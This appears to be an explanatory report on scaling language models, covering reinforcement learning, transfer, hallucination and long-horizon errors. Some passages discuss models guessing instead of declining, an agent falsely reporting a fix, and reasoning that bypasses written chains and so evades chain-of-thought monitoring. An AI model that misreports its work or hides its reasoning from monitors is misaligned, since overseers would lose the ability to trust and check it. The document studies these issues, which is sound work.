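# Whether reasoning, long-horizon autonomy and grounding combine as language models are scaled

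## The question and the concepts it uses

A large language model is a neural network that learns, from a very large amount of text, to predict how a text continues. Developers have used such models to build systems that solve hard mathematical problems, repair software over many hours and act on feedback from computers, laboratory instruments and robots. These uses draw on three abilities. Reasoning is reaching a correct answer through intermediate steps. Long-horizon autonomy is completing a task of many dependent steps without human help. Grounding is the connection of a model's words and plans to the things they are about.

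Reasoning, long-horizon autonomy and grounding have all improved as developers scaled language models, meaning they spent more computation on them. It is less clear whether the three improve for the same reason, and whether a model can use them together through one long piece of work that nobody fully specified beforehand. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that many forecasts of explosive AI progress assume AI systems will soon do AI research. A research project needs all three abilities for weeks on end.

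### How a model becomes an agent

Training starts with pretraining, in which developers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes the model's input as a sequence of text without its last word. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to give the actual next token a higher probability, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

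The usual measure of success is the pretraining loss. For a text of N tokens that the model has not seen, it is

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, e raised to the power L. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing blindly among ten equally likely continuations. Lower is better, and anything that makes text predictable can lower it: grammar, facts, the way a calculation proceeds from line to line.

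A pretrained model continues text, which is different from doing what a user wants, so developers add a second stage, reinforcement learning. They give the model a problem, let it write several attempts, score each one and adjust the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The score often comes from an automatic check of whether the answer matches a known answer or the program passes its tests. If the model makes sixteen attempts at a programming problem and three pass, the update raises the probability of those three and lowers that of the other thirteen. If all sixteen fail, they all get the same score, and the model learns nothing from that problem under methods that compare attempts with one another. This kind of reinforcement learning therefore needs a model that already succeeds occasionally.

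To make an agent, developers put a trained model inside a harness (some researchers say "scaffold"), which is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. The model writes a command. The harness carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads before writing the next command. The weights normally stay fixed during a task, so any information the agent gains is stored in that text or in files it has saved.

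For example, an agent might be given a complaint that an online shop charges some customers twice, along with access to the shop's code. It finds the code that handles payments and learns from the log that the shop resends a charge whenever the payment service responds slowly. It writes a test that simulates a slow response, runs it and sees two charges. It then changes the code so that each order carries an identifier and the payment service ignores repeats. When it runs all the tests, the new test passes, but an old test for refunds now fails. The agent fixes that too, reruns all the tests and reports what it changed.

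### Three kinds of scaling

Developers can use more computation for pretraining, for reinforcement learning or for producing a single answer. "Scaling" can mean any of these, and people who disagree about whether scaling works sometimes mean different things by it.

Scaling pretraining means training a larger model or training it on more data. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from increasing pretraining by a factor of a million, after which the effort moved to reinforcement learning and pretraining advanced little. That description of pretraining after GPT-4 is now out of date. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of data from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining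 loss*, fitted two straight lines to the logarithm of perplexity. They found that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Better data or a better training method can lower loss with no additional computation, so these figures show that pretraining improved faster, but not that scaling was the cause.

Scaling reinforcement learning means using more problems, more attempts at each and more updates. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the effects of this scaling do not show up in pretraining loss. These effects can be large. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

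Computation per answer is the computation a finished model uses on one problem. The model can write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, or make many attempts from which the developer selects. The effect of this computation is hard to separate from that of reinforcement learning, which is largely what teaches models to use a long chain well. The o3 model also writes such chains, so Lorica's comparison changes both things at once. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running sum of numbers looked up in a list. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not manage four steps in one go, while its "thinking" version, R1, managed more than 100. This comparison also changes both things, because R1 had room to write out its steps and the reinforcement learning that made this useful.

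The returns to one kind of scaling also depend on the others. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports, from experiments using more than 400,000 GPU hours, that performance rose with computation along an S-shaped curve before levelling off, and that a larger model levelled off higher. Microsoft AI (2026) says it designed the reinforcement learning for its model MAI-Thinking-1 to produce "log-linear" gains over thousands of steps, meaning that each equal improvement requires multiplying the effort by the same factor again. The two descriptions are compatible because the middle of an S-shaped curve looks much like a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

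### What each ability is, and how it fails

Reasoning counts here whether or not the model writes down its steps. A tester can measure it as the share of unfamiliar problems that a model answers correctly, using problems short enough that a copying slip is unlikely to decide the result. Short problems matter because Sinha and colleagues separate planning, which is deciding what steps to take, from execution, which is carrying them out, and argue that researchers have mistaken failures of execution on long problems for an inability to reason. In the shop, the agent would fail at reasoning if it read a log with two charges and a timeout between them and wrongly concluded that the customer had clicked twice, despite having all the evidence it needed.

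A task tests long-horizon autonomy only if its steps depend on one another. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, explains that a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task. METR's typical long task is debugging in which each repair uncovers a new problem. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the common measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can handle, not how long the agent runs, and METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Even a small chance of error per step becomes serious over enough steps. In the shop, the agent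 might diagnose the fault correctly and still fail because its repair breaks refunds, the repair to refunds breaks the monthly accounts, and at the sixtieth step it puts back the line it took out at the tenth.

Grounding fails when the agent repairs a copy of the payment file that the live shop never loads. The tests on the copy pass, and the agent reports that the double charges have stopped. Its analysis of the code is sound and the task is short, but "the payment file" in its report refers to the wrong file. A tester can measure grounding by comparing what a model reports with an independent record of the facts. For a stricter test, the tester can change the facts, such as by making the live shop fail again, and check whether the agent's words and actions change with them.

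In an odder case, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents six days and $3,000 of model use to carry out a research project. The agents rushed through their first exploration within hours and left more than half of the money unspent, although they could see their usage and were encouraged to use the rest. Kirgis and colleagues call this poor resource awareness. It could also reasonably count as weak grounding, since the words "six days" had little connection to how the agents used their time, but bad planning would be an equally fair description. The three abilities overlap, and an improvement in any one of them can lengthen a time horizon.

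### Checkable and open-ended tasks

A task is checkable if a program can decide, fairly quickly and with little computation, whether an attempt succeeded. It is open-ended if its goal, steps or standard of success are not fully specified in advance and no program can fully check the result. Fixing the double charge is checkable once somebody has written a test that fails as long as the fault exists. "Make our payment system more dependable" is open-ended because the agent has to choose which weaknesses matter, what would count as an improvement and when to stop. Whether a task is checkable does not depend on its length. For example, a mathematical proof may take months to find but only minutes for a computer to verify.

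AI research includes both kinds of task. Kirgis and colleagues list many evaluations in which a program scores the outcome, such as MLE-Bench, where agents enter 75 data-science competitions. They contrast these with choosing which hypotheses to consider, deciding what evidence would settle a question, and recognising that an approach has failed.

The distinction affects both training and measurement. Reinforcement learning needs scores, so it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites a report in MIT Technology Review. METR built its time-horizon tasks to be self-contained, with success criteria that a program can evaluate, and warns that most jobs are messier. Open-ended work needs human judges, who are slow and disagree. Kirgis and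 colleagues recount that when the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run. Kirgis and colleagues instead had researchers grade an agent's attempt at a question the researchers had just spent months on. The grades were better informed, but the study could cover only two papers. Regardless of what the models can do, evidence on open-ended work will be thinner than evidence on checkable work for some time.

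Todd (2026) says in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* that verifiability is a matter of degree. Todd's example is a benchmark in which experts score more than a thousand philosophical and conceptual arguments, and models then score the same arguments. This gives a numerical measure of how closely a model agrees with the experts on questions no program can settle. That agreement is close to good judgment only if the experts are good judges.

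### Four meanings of "combine"

The claim that reasoning, long-horizon autonomy and grounding combine as models are scaled can mean four things, and evidence for one may not support another.

1. *Common origin*: each ability arises from scaling. The best evidence comes from training many models that differ only in the computation spent on one stage, and testing each for the ability. *EvoLM* (2025) is a study of this design, with more than 100 models trained from scratch across different model sizes and amounts of data. Its models have one and four billion parameters (weights), which is small, so it cannot rule out abilities that appear only in larger ones. An ability that stayed flat as computation grew, and improved only once developers added something else, would count against common origin.

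2. *Rising together*: models that are better at one ability are better at the others. Testing this takes separate scores for each ability across many models. A plain correlation is weak evidence, because newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, and any two abilities that improve over the years will correlate. It is more telling to compare models of similar date and training computation and ask whether the better reasoner among them is also the better grounded.

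3. *Transfer*: training one ability improves another. Here the evidence has to be an experiment. Researchers train a model on, say, mathematics problems alone, test it before and after on long software repairs, and compare it with a copy that received the same amount of unrelated training. Two abilities can rise together for years with no transfer, if developers simply train both.

4. *Joint use*: all three abilities work at once in a single task. This calls for long tasks that need all of them, with a score for the finished result, and it helps to have scores for each ability on the same tasks with the other demands removed. Suppose an agent meets each of the three demands separately on 90% of the tasks. If the failures are independent, it should complete about 73% of the full tasks (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If the same tasks cause all the failures, it should complete 90%, and if no two failures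 coincide, 70%. A result well below 70% would mean that combining the abilities is itself difficult, beyond the weakness of each.

### Three views

On one view, more computation for pretraining, reinforcement learning and individual answers will be enough to produce all three abilities and their joint use, with general methods much like today's. Pachocki (2026) comes close to this view in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where he describes the techniques behind modern AI as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. But his claim is about where the intelligence of current systems comes from, and someone could accept it while doubting that scaling will lead models to use the three abilities together.

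Others hold that models need to learn from the results of their own actions, or need a different architecture, because training on prediction and checkable problems leaves out something that long practical work requires. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) make a related argument. They attribute the uneven abilities of current systems to a missing training signal for functions that are hard to infer from behaviour alone, such as lifelong learning, and propose training data from neuroscience as a remedy.

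The third view is that models improve more slowly at open-ended work than at checkable work. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between the two. This view is compatible with either of the others, since slow progress might come from a missing ingredient or merely from scores that are expensive to collect. Todd rejects it, arguing that people confuse being worse at something with improving slowly at it. The third view requires the lag on open-ended work to grow, and if models stay two years behind, they are improving at both kinds of work at the same pace.

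## How scaling produces reasoning

### What pretraining contributes

Pretraining directly improves only prediction, but predicting some text well requires working something out. For example, a text might read "The train leaves at 9:40 and the journey takes 2 hours 35 minutes, so it arrives at", followed by "12:15". A model that has learned only which words tend to follow which will spread its probability over many times of day, and it can lower its loss here only by doing something equivalent to the addition. Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor, which is equivalent because an ideal code needs −log₂ p bits to store a token to which the model gave probability p, so a better predictor fits the same text into less space.

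As developers add computation, the loss falls along a smooth curve, which researchers usually describe with a power law:

L(C) = L∞ + a × C^(−b).

C is the amount of computation used in pretraining. L∞ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computation, because no model can predict everything an author will write. Researchers estimate the constants a and b from smaller training runs, and b is small. If b were 0.05, ten times the computation would reduce the loss above L∞ by 11%, and halving it would take about a million times the computation.

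Test scores can jump even when the curve is this smooth. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and every token has to be right. If the model gets each token right with probability 0.80, it gets the whole answer right about 1% of the time (0.80^20). At 0.90 it succeeds 12% of the time, and at 0.99, 82%. A score that counts only whole answers would stay near zero for a long time and then climb steeply, even though the model had been improving steadily.

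For the same reason, a small fall in loss can make a whole answer much more likely. The probability of a 20-token answer is e^(−20L), where L is the average loss on its tokens. Cotra and Denain date the break in OpenAI's trend to February 2026, after which log-perplexity fell by 0.156 a year. If that figure is in natural logarithms and the fall is the same for every token, one year would multiply the answer's probability by about 23, such as from 2% to 45%. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, it would have risen from 2% to 3%. This is not a forecast, because real gains are uneven and much of the loss on a codebase probably comes from names and comments that have little to do with reasoning.

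In 2022 and 2023, researchers argued about "emergent abilities", which small models appeared to lack and larger ones appeared to acquire abruptly. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) summed up two objections in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*: some smaller models also did well on the tasks, and the abruptness might come from all-or-nothing scoring. They proposed comparing models by pretraining loss instead of size or computation, and found that models of different sizes performed alike when their losses were equal.

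Bradley, Biderman, Koyejo and colleagues (2024) studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and found that each step in turning a model's probabilities into a score weakens the statistical link between the score and scale. For example, a model that assigns a probability of 0.30 to the right option and 0.31 to a wrong one scores zero on that question. If slightly more training swaps the two figures, it scores one. The dispute about sudden jumps in scores has mostly ended. A jump in scores does not require a jump inside the model, although some abilities may still arrive abruptly, and loss alone is a poor guide to when a particular ability will show up on a particular test.

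### Reinforcement learning, step by step

Much of the published work on reinforcement learning with checkable answers uses group relative policy optimisation or a close variant of it. For each problem the model writes a group of attempts, often 16, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. The reward r is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The size of the update depends on how much better or worse each attempt did than the group as a whole. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, write this "advantage" as

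advantage = (r − mean reward of the group) / (σ + ε),

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and σ is 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the correct attempts and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to these advantages. The advantages of all 16 attempts sum to zero.

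Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If the model starts with a useless substitution and then recovers, the tokens in that substitution still get +1.73, like all the others. Good steps turn up more often in attempts that succeed, so the procedure does sort them from bad ones, but only over a great many groups.

Correct attempts get larger advantages when they are rarer. If 1 attempt in 16 is correct, its advantage is +3.87, and if 15 are correct, each gets +0.26. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, the average size of the advantages is 2√(p(1 − p)), which is largest when p is one half and zero when the model always succeeds or always fails. Yang and colleagues use this average to estimate how much a model can currently learn from a type of problem. Developers need harder problems as the model improves, because it stops learning from problems it always solves.

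The procedure limits each update to keep one lucky group from changing the model too much. In the experiments in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a correct attempt stops raising a token's probability once it reaches 1.28 times its earlier value, and a wrong attempt stops lowering it at 0.8 times. Each main run had 200 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 attempts per problem, for a total of about 1.6 million attempts.

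That is still small by industrial standards. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues note in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU hours of reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of the compute used for its pretraining, and that OpenAI increased this kind of training more than tenfold from its model o1 to o3.

### Predicting the returns

Khatri and colleagues describe the S-shaped curve of reinforcement learning with a "log-sigmoid" law:

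R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B).

R(C) is the share of attempts that succeed after reinforcement learning with an amount C of computation. R0 is that share before this training, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. Cmid is the computation at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If a model starts at 30%, its ceiling is 61% and B is 1, it reaches 45.5% at Cmid. A tenfold increase in computation then adds almost 13 points, bringing it to 58.2%, and another tenfold increase adds 2.5 points, bringing it to 60.7%.

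Khatri and colleagues fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU hours of a run with an eight-billion-parameter model, then continued the run to 100,000. The later results lay close to the extrapolated curve. The ceiling depended on engineering as well as on the model. More precise arithmetic in the network's final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, while choices such as the order of the training problems mostly changed how fast the model reached it. A run that levels off may therefore have reached the limit of the training method rather than the limit of the model.

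Khatri and colleagues made these fits using 1,000 problems held out from the training collection. Cheng and colleagues tested the law on other kinds of problem. They fitted it to the first 200 steps and extrapolated to step 350, almost doubling the computation. The law predicted results well on mathematics, the subject of the training, and less well on programming and planning. A straight line on a logarithmic scale fitted the first 200 steps about as well as the law did. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off.

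The estimated ceilings can be unreliable. For the run with mathematics and code, Cheng and colleagues' fit put the ceiling on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, at 48.5% when they measured computation in GPU hours and at 38.0% when they measured it in training steps. The model had already reached 36.7%. For the run with mathematics alone, the GPU-hour fit put the ceiling at 100% and the curve's midpoint beyond a million GPU hours, although the run had lasted only a few thousand. The early part of an S-curve provides very little information about its ceiling unless the curve has already begun to level off.

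### Does this training add reasoning or select it?

Reinforcement learning can only reward attempts that the model has written. Researchers therefore disagree about whether it teaches models new ways to reason or makes them better at choosing among those they learned in pretraining. Pachocki (2026) leans towards the second view in *An Alien Mind*, where he recalls OpenAI's early results from 2023 as "unlocking" pretrained models' ability to form their own chains of thought.

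The usual evidence is Pass@N, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For example, a base model (one that has had only pretraining) might solve one problem on 20% of attempts and another on 0.5%. After reinforcement learning, it might solve the first on 80% of attempts and never solve the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt would rise from about 10% to 40%. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

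Yang Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that trained models solved more problems than their base models when given few attempts, but fewer when given many. In the same year, Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained for longer and found the opposite, with models solving problems they could not solve before. To reconcile the two findings, Cheng and colleagues trained two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, on 48,000 mathematics problems, and trained a second copy of Qwen with 5,000 programming problems added. They then sampled 1,024 attempts per problem from each model.

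Training Qwen on mathematics lowered its Pass@1024, the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, on some tasks and raised it on others. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, single-attempt success rose from 15.7% to 33.5% but Pass@1024 fell from 90% to 83%. On the easier MATH500, Pass@1024 fell from 97.8% to 96.6%. On BoxNet, where the model plans moves that bring coloured boxes to their targets, single-attempt success rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and Pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51%. Adding code to the training raised Pass@1024 on BoxNet to 67%. Gemma's Pass@1024 on BoxNet rose from 16% to 30% even though its single-attempt success fell from 9.1% to 7.3%. In general, Pass@1024 rose most where the base model had rarely succeeded.

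The mathematical losses are weaker evidence than they look. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so the fall from 90% to 83% amounts to two questions. In 1,024 attempts at each, the base model had solved one three times and the other once. On AIME 2025 Qwen gained two questions, and Cheng and colleagues calculate that chance could easily explain either change (p = 0.5). AIME answers are also whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing blindly 1,024 times per question would get about 64% of the questions right at least once. BoxNet requires a complete plan, which is much harder to produce by accident, so the gains there are more convincing. In one BoxNet puzzle Gemma went from no successes in 1,024 attempts to 749.

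The base models also needed many attempts to catch up. After reinforcement learning, Qwen was still ahead of its base model at 256 attempts per question on AIME 2024 and at 64 on MATH500. Training had improved results on these tests for people who use a model in the ordinary way, with one or a few attempts.

To study how the models solved problems, Cheng and colleagues also had Qwen answer 240 questions 16 times each, before and after training on mathematics. They used another language model to describe the main idea, or "route", of each solution and group the solutions by route. Two versions of the same calculation count as one route, while searching through all cases and simplifying an equation count as two. The average number of routes per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. One programming task was to find the smallest difference between two list elements that lie at least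 a given distance apart. Before training, eight attempts used binary search, six compared every pair and two sorted the positions by value. After training, all 16 used binary search.

In 12.7% of its answers, the trained model followed a route that none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question had used. On one question, the base model compared pairs of positions all 16 times, while the trained model used binary search in 11 of its 16 answers. These routes may not be new to the model, because a route that the base model took 5% of the time would have a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

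To explain how coverage can move both ways, Cheng and colleagues built a mathematical model in which a language model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Training favours strategies that worked on the training problems, and the preference spreads to a new problem to the extent that the model represents the two in similar ways. Eventually the model uses only the favoured strategies, in the same proportions to one another as before. Its chance of picking one that works on the new problem is then

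P(favoured and works) / P(favoured),

with both probabilities taken from the base model. Say the base model picks search 30% of the time, sorting 10% and something else 60%, and only sorting works. If training has favoured search and sorting, the chance of success rises from 10% to 10/40, or 25%. If it has favoured search alone, the chance falls to zero.

The proof relies on simplifying assumptions, such as that the representations of different training problems do not overlap. It shows that selection alone can widen coverage as well as narrow it, so wider coverage does not prove that a model has learned new strategies. Real models may still do more than select. Current evidence fits a mixture of selection and new strategies, with selection accounting for most of the change, at least in models of this size and with fairly short training.

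Training can make a model reliable at long solutions it would otherwise almost never complete, even if it only selects among steps the base model can already take. In a solution with 50 decisions, a model that gets each one right 80% of the time completes the solution about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises that accuracy to 95%, the model succeeds about once in 13 attempts.

### Gains outside the training subject

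If training changes which strategies a model prefers, practice in mathematics should help some other tasks and harm others. Cheng and colleagues found both effects. Their scores below are percentages before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics alone.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
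| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (correct tool calls) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| HaluEval (spotting false answers) | 35.8 | 29.1 | 61.2 | 60.2 |

Qwen improved on eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics, and Gemma improved on four. The same problems made Qwen better at planning and worse at calling tools, but made Gemma worse at planning and better at calling tools. Nobody could have predicted these results from the mathematics scores, which rose for Qwen and mostly rose for Gemma.

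After training on mathematics alone, Qwen had trouble with tools because it kept generating text after making the correct call. In one example, the prompt was for five facts about axolotls, and the right response was a single call to a tool that supplies them. The base model made the call and stopped. The trained model made the same call, then generated a request for the tool's output, added made-up exchanges and repeated the call several times, which counted as a failure. The tendency to continue may well help in a long calculation, but it is a drawback for agents, which depend on precise tool calls.

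Imitation learning produced larger gains and larger losses than reinforcement learning. Cheng and colleagues trained other copies of the two models to reproduce 40,000 solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B. This raised Qwen's score on AIME 2024 to 63.0%, compared with 33.1% for reinforcement learning in the same set of tests. But Qwen's programming score on LiveCodeBench fell from 29.4% to 18.8%, and Gemma got worse on all 14 tests outside mathematics. According to Cheng and colleagues' analysis, reinforcement learning does less damage because it strengthens any strategy that works, while imitation strengthens only the ones the teacher model demonstrated.

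Mathematics may not be the best subject for building general reasoning. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and Llama3.2-3B on one type of problem at a time, using 1,000 problems of each type. Training on questions about tables raised accuracy on simulation problems by 14.6 percentage points, while training on mathematics raised it by only 5.0. Training on an even mixture of six subjects beat training on any single subject on every test, including the test in that subject. Results improved further when they sampled a subject more often if training on it pushed the network's weights in the same direction as training on the other subjects. Both models are small by current standards, and larger ones might transfer skills between subjects more easily.

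### Computation per answer

Writing out steps helps partly because a standard transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers. This limits how many operations it can do in sequence before producing the next token. If the model writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result in another pass through the layers. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026), a survey, explains that long chains of such steps provably extend what a transformer can compute. They also let the model try several approaches within one answer and go back to correct earlier steps, according to the survey.

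Reinforcement learning and computation per answer are partly interchangeable. On AIME 2024, Qwen's base model solved 32.3% of the questions at least once in four attempts, and the model trained on mathematics solved 33.5% in one. For a user who could tell which of the four answers was right, training therefore saved about three attempts in four. The base model reached 66% with 64 attempts, but using that result requires a checker that picks out the correct attempt. Without one, a developer can take the most common answer, which fails whenever the model makes the same mistake more often than it succeeds. Open-ended tasks have no such checker, so developers mostly can't improve results on them by sampling more attempts.

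General trends show the combined effect of training models on long chains and letting them use those chains. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures of progress since 2023, including a combined capability index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Three of the four showed an acceleration. A separate straight line for reasoning models fit best, with a single jump followed by improvement two to three times as fast as that of other models. Reasoning models also tend to be newer and to come from developers with more computation, so the written chains may not account for the whole difference.

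Writing more reasoning steps does not always improve a model's answer. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measured how much each written step influenced the final answer. On school mathematics problems with about six steps, steps after the fifth no longer had any influence. On bracket-matching exercises, the same was true of steps after about 80% of the chain. In one set of logic problems, a version of Gemma had already computed the correct answer internally, and later steps interfered with it. These chains had at most 16 steps, whereas current models may write thousands of words, so the same proportions may not hold for them. Still, the results suggest that an answer's length is not a reliable measure of how much useful reasoning went into it.

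### Reasoning without written steps

Models can also solve problems without writing out their reasoning first, and better pretraining improves this ability. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) examined how pretraining, architecture and reinforcement learning affect OpenAI's models. Lower perplexity after pretraining was associated with better unwritten reasoning, as were some architectural changes. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, could increase a model's control over what its written reasoning contains.

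draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects further evidence that perplexity and unwritten reasoning improve together. The post also mentions reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a "looped" transformer, one that sends a token through the same layers several times. If the reports are right, such a model could take more steps in sequence before it writes a word, which would get around the limit that makes written chains so useful.

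This is some of the better evidence that reasoning originates in pretraining and that later training mostly builds on it. A model that answers immediately cannot benefit from a long written chain of reasoning, so its success must come from what the network can do in a single pass. However, newer models differ in data, architecture and size as well as in perplexity, which confounds the result, and draganover asks all the leading laboratories to publish the figures needed for a proper comparison. The finding also makes reasoning harder to study, because the more a model works out without writing it down, the less its written steps reveal about how it reached an answer. Analyses like Cheng and colleagues' count of routes depend on reading those steps.

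### Knowing when not to answer

A model that reasons well may still answer confidently when it does not know. Rewarding only correct answers encourages this. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". If a wrong answer scored -1 instead, guessing would score higher on average only when the model was more likely to be right than wrong. Cheng and colleagues used the first kind of reward for mathematics when they trained Qwen, and its score for spotting false answers fell from 35.8% to 29.1%, although one such test cannot show that the rewards caused the drop.

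AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge, reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of the questions a model did not answer correctly on which it guessed instead of declining. On the firm's results page, *All evaluations*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest hallucination rates, at about 4%.

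Other leading models guess far more often. In November 2026 the firm reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of such questions at maximum effort, and in October it had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. LFM3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a phone, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. A model evidently does not need to be large to decline to answer, and the differences between the largest models probably depend more on how their developers trained them than on how much computation they used.

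More effort per answer may make guessing worse. In October the firm reported 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and it now lists 4% at medium effort, though the test may have changed slightly in between.

A model that answers more questions correctly can also give more wrong answers. Suppose one model answers 79 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrong on half of the rest, while another answers 50 correctly and guesses wrong on 4% of the rest. The first gives about ten wrong answers and the second gives two. The first model scores about 20 points higher on Artificial Analysis' net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones and does not penalise refusals. A user who cannot check the answers might reasonably choose the second.

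## How errors over many steps limit task length

### One formula, two conclusions

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and any error ruins the task. Its chance of completing a task of t steps is then p^t, which approaches zero as t grows for any p below 1. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this argument against language models in a debate in March 2023. Sinha and colleagues cite his slides, one of which is titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model generates each token from the tokens before it, including those it generated itself.

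The longest task that the agent completes with probability s has a length H for which p^H = s. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

For a success rate of one half (s = 0.5), H is about 7 steps at p = 0.9, 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 steps at p = 0.999. Requiring a higher success rate makes H much shorter. With p = 0.999, an agent that has to succeed 99% of the time can manage only about 10 steps.

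The same formula also gives grounds for optimism, because halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete. When p is close to 1, H is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. Improving from 99% to 99.5% is a small gain on a test of single steps, but it raises H from 69 to 138, and another quarter of a percentage point doubles H again. Scores on short questions can therefore appear to level off while the length of task a model can complete keeps growing exponentially. Sinha and colleagues call this the "illusion of diminishing returns" in the title of their paper.

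LeCun's argument holds p fixed and lets the task grow, while Sinha and colleagues let p improve. The formula does not predict how quickly p will improve. It also assumes that p stays the same throughout a task and that the agent never corrects an error, and either assumption may be wrong. Agents will fail sooner than the formula predicts if mistakes become more frequent as a task goes on, and will last longer if they repair their mistakes.

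### Execution with the plan supplied

In Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task, the prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The task measures execution alone, because the words serve as the plan and the dictionary holds all the knowledge the model needs.

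One study tested Qwen3 models at four sizes, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 models at 4, 12 and 27 billion, and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. But Qwen3-32B, the best of them, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more steps, although they were barely more accurate on the first step. Sinha and colleagues tested too few model sizes to fit a scaling law, but they saw no sign that the gains were shrinking. For Gemma 3 12B, sampling several answers on each turn and taking the most common one helped only slightly, so the advantage of larger models seems to come from more than averaging out random errors.

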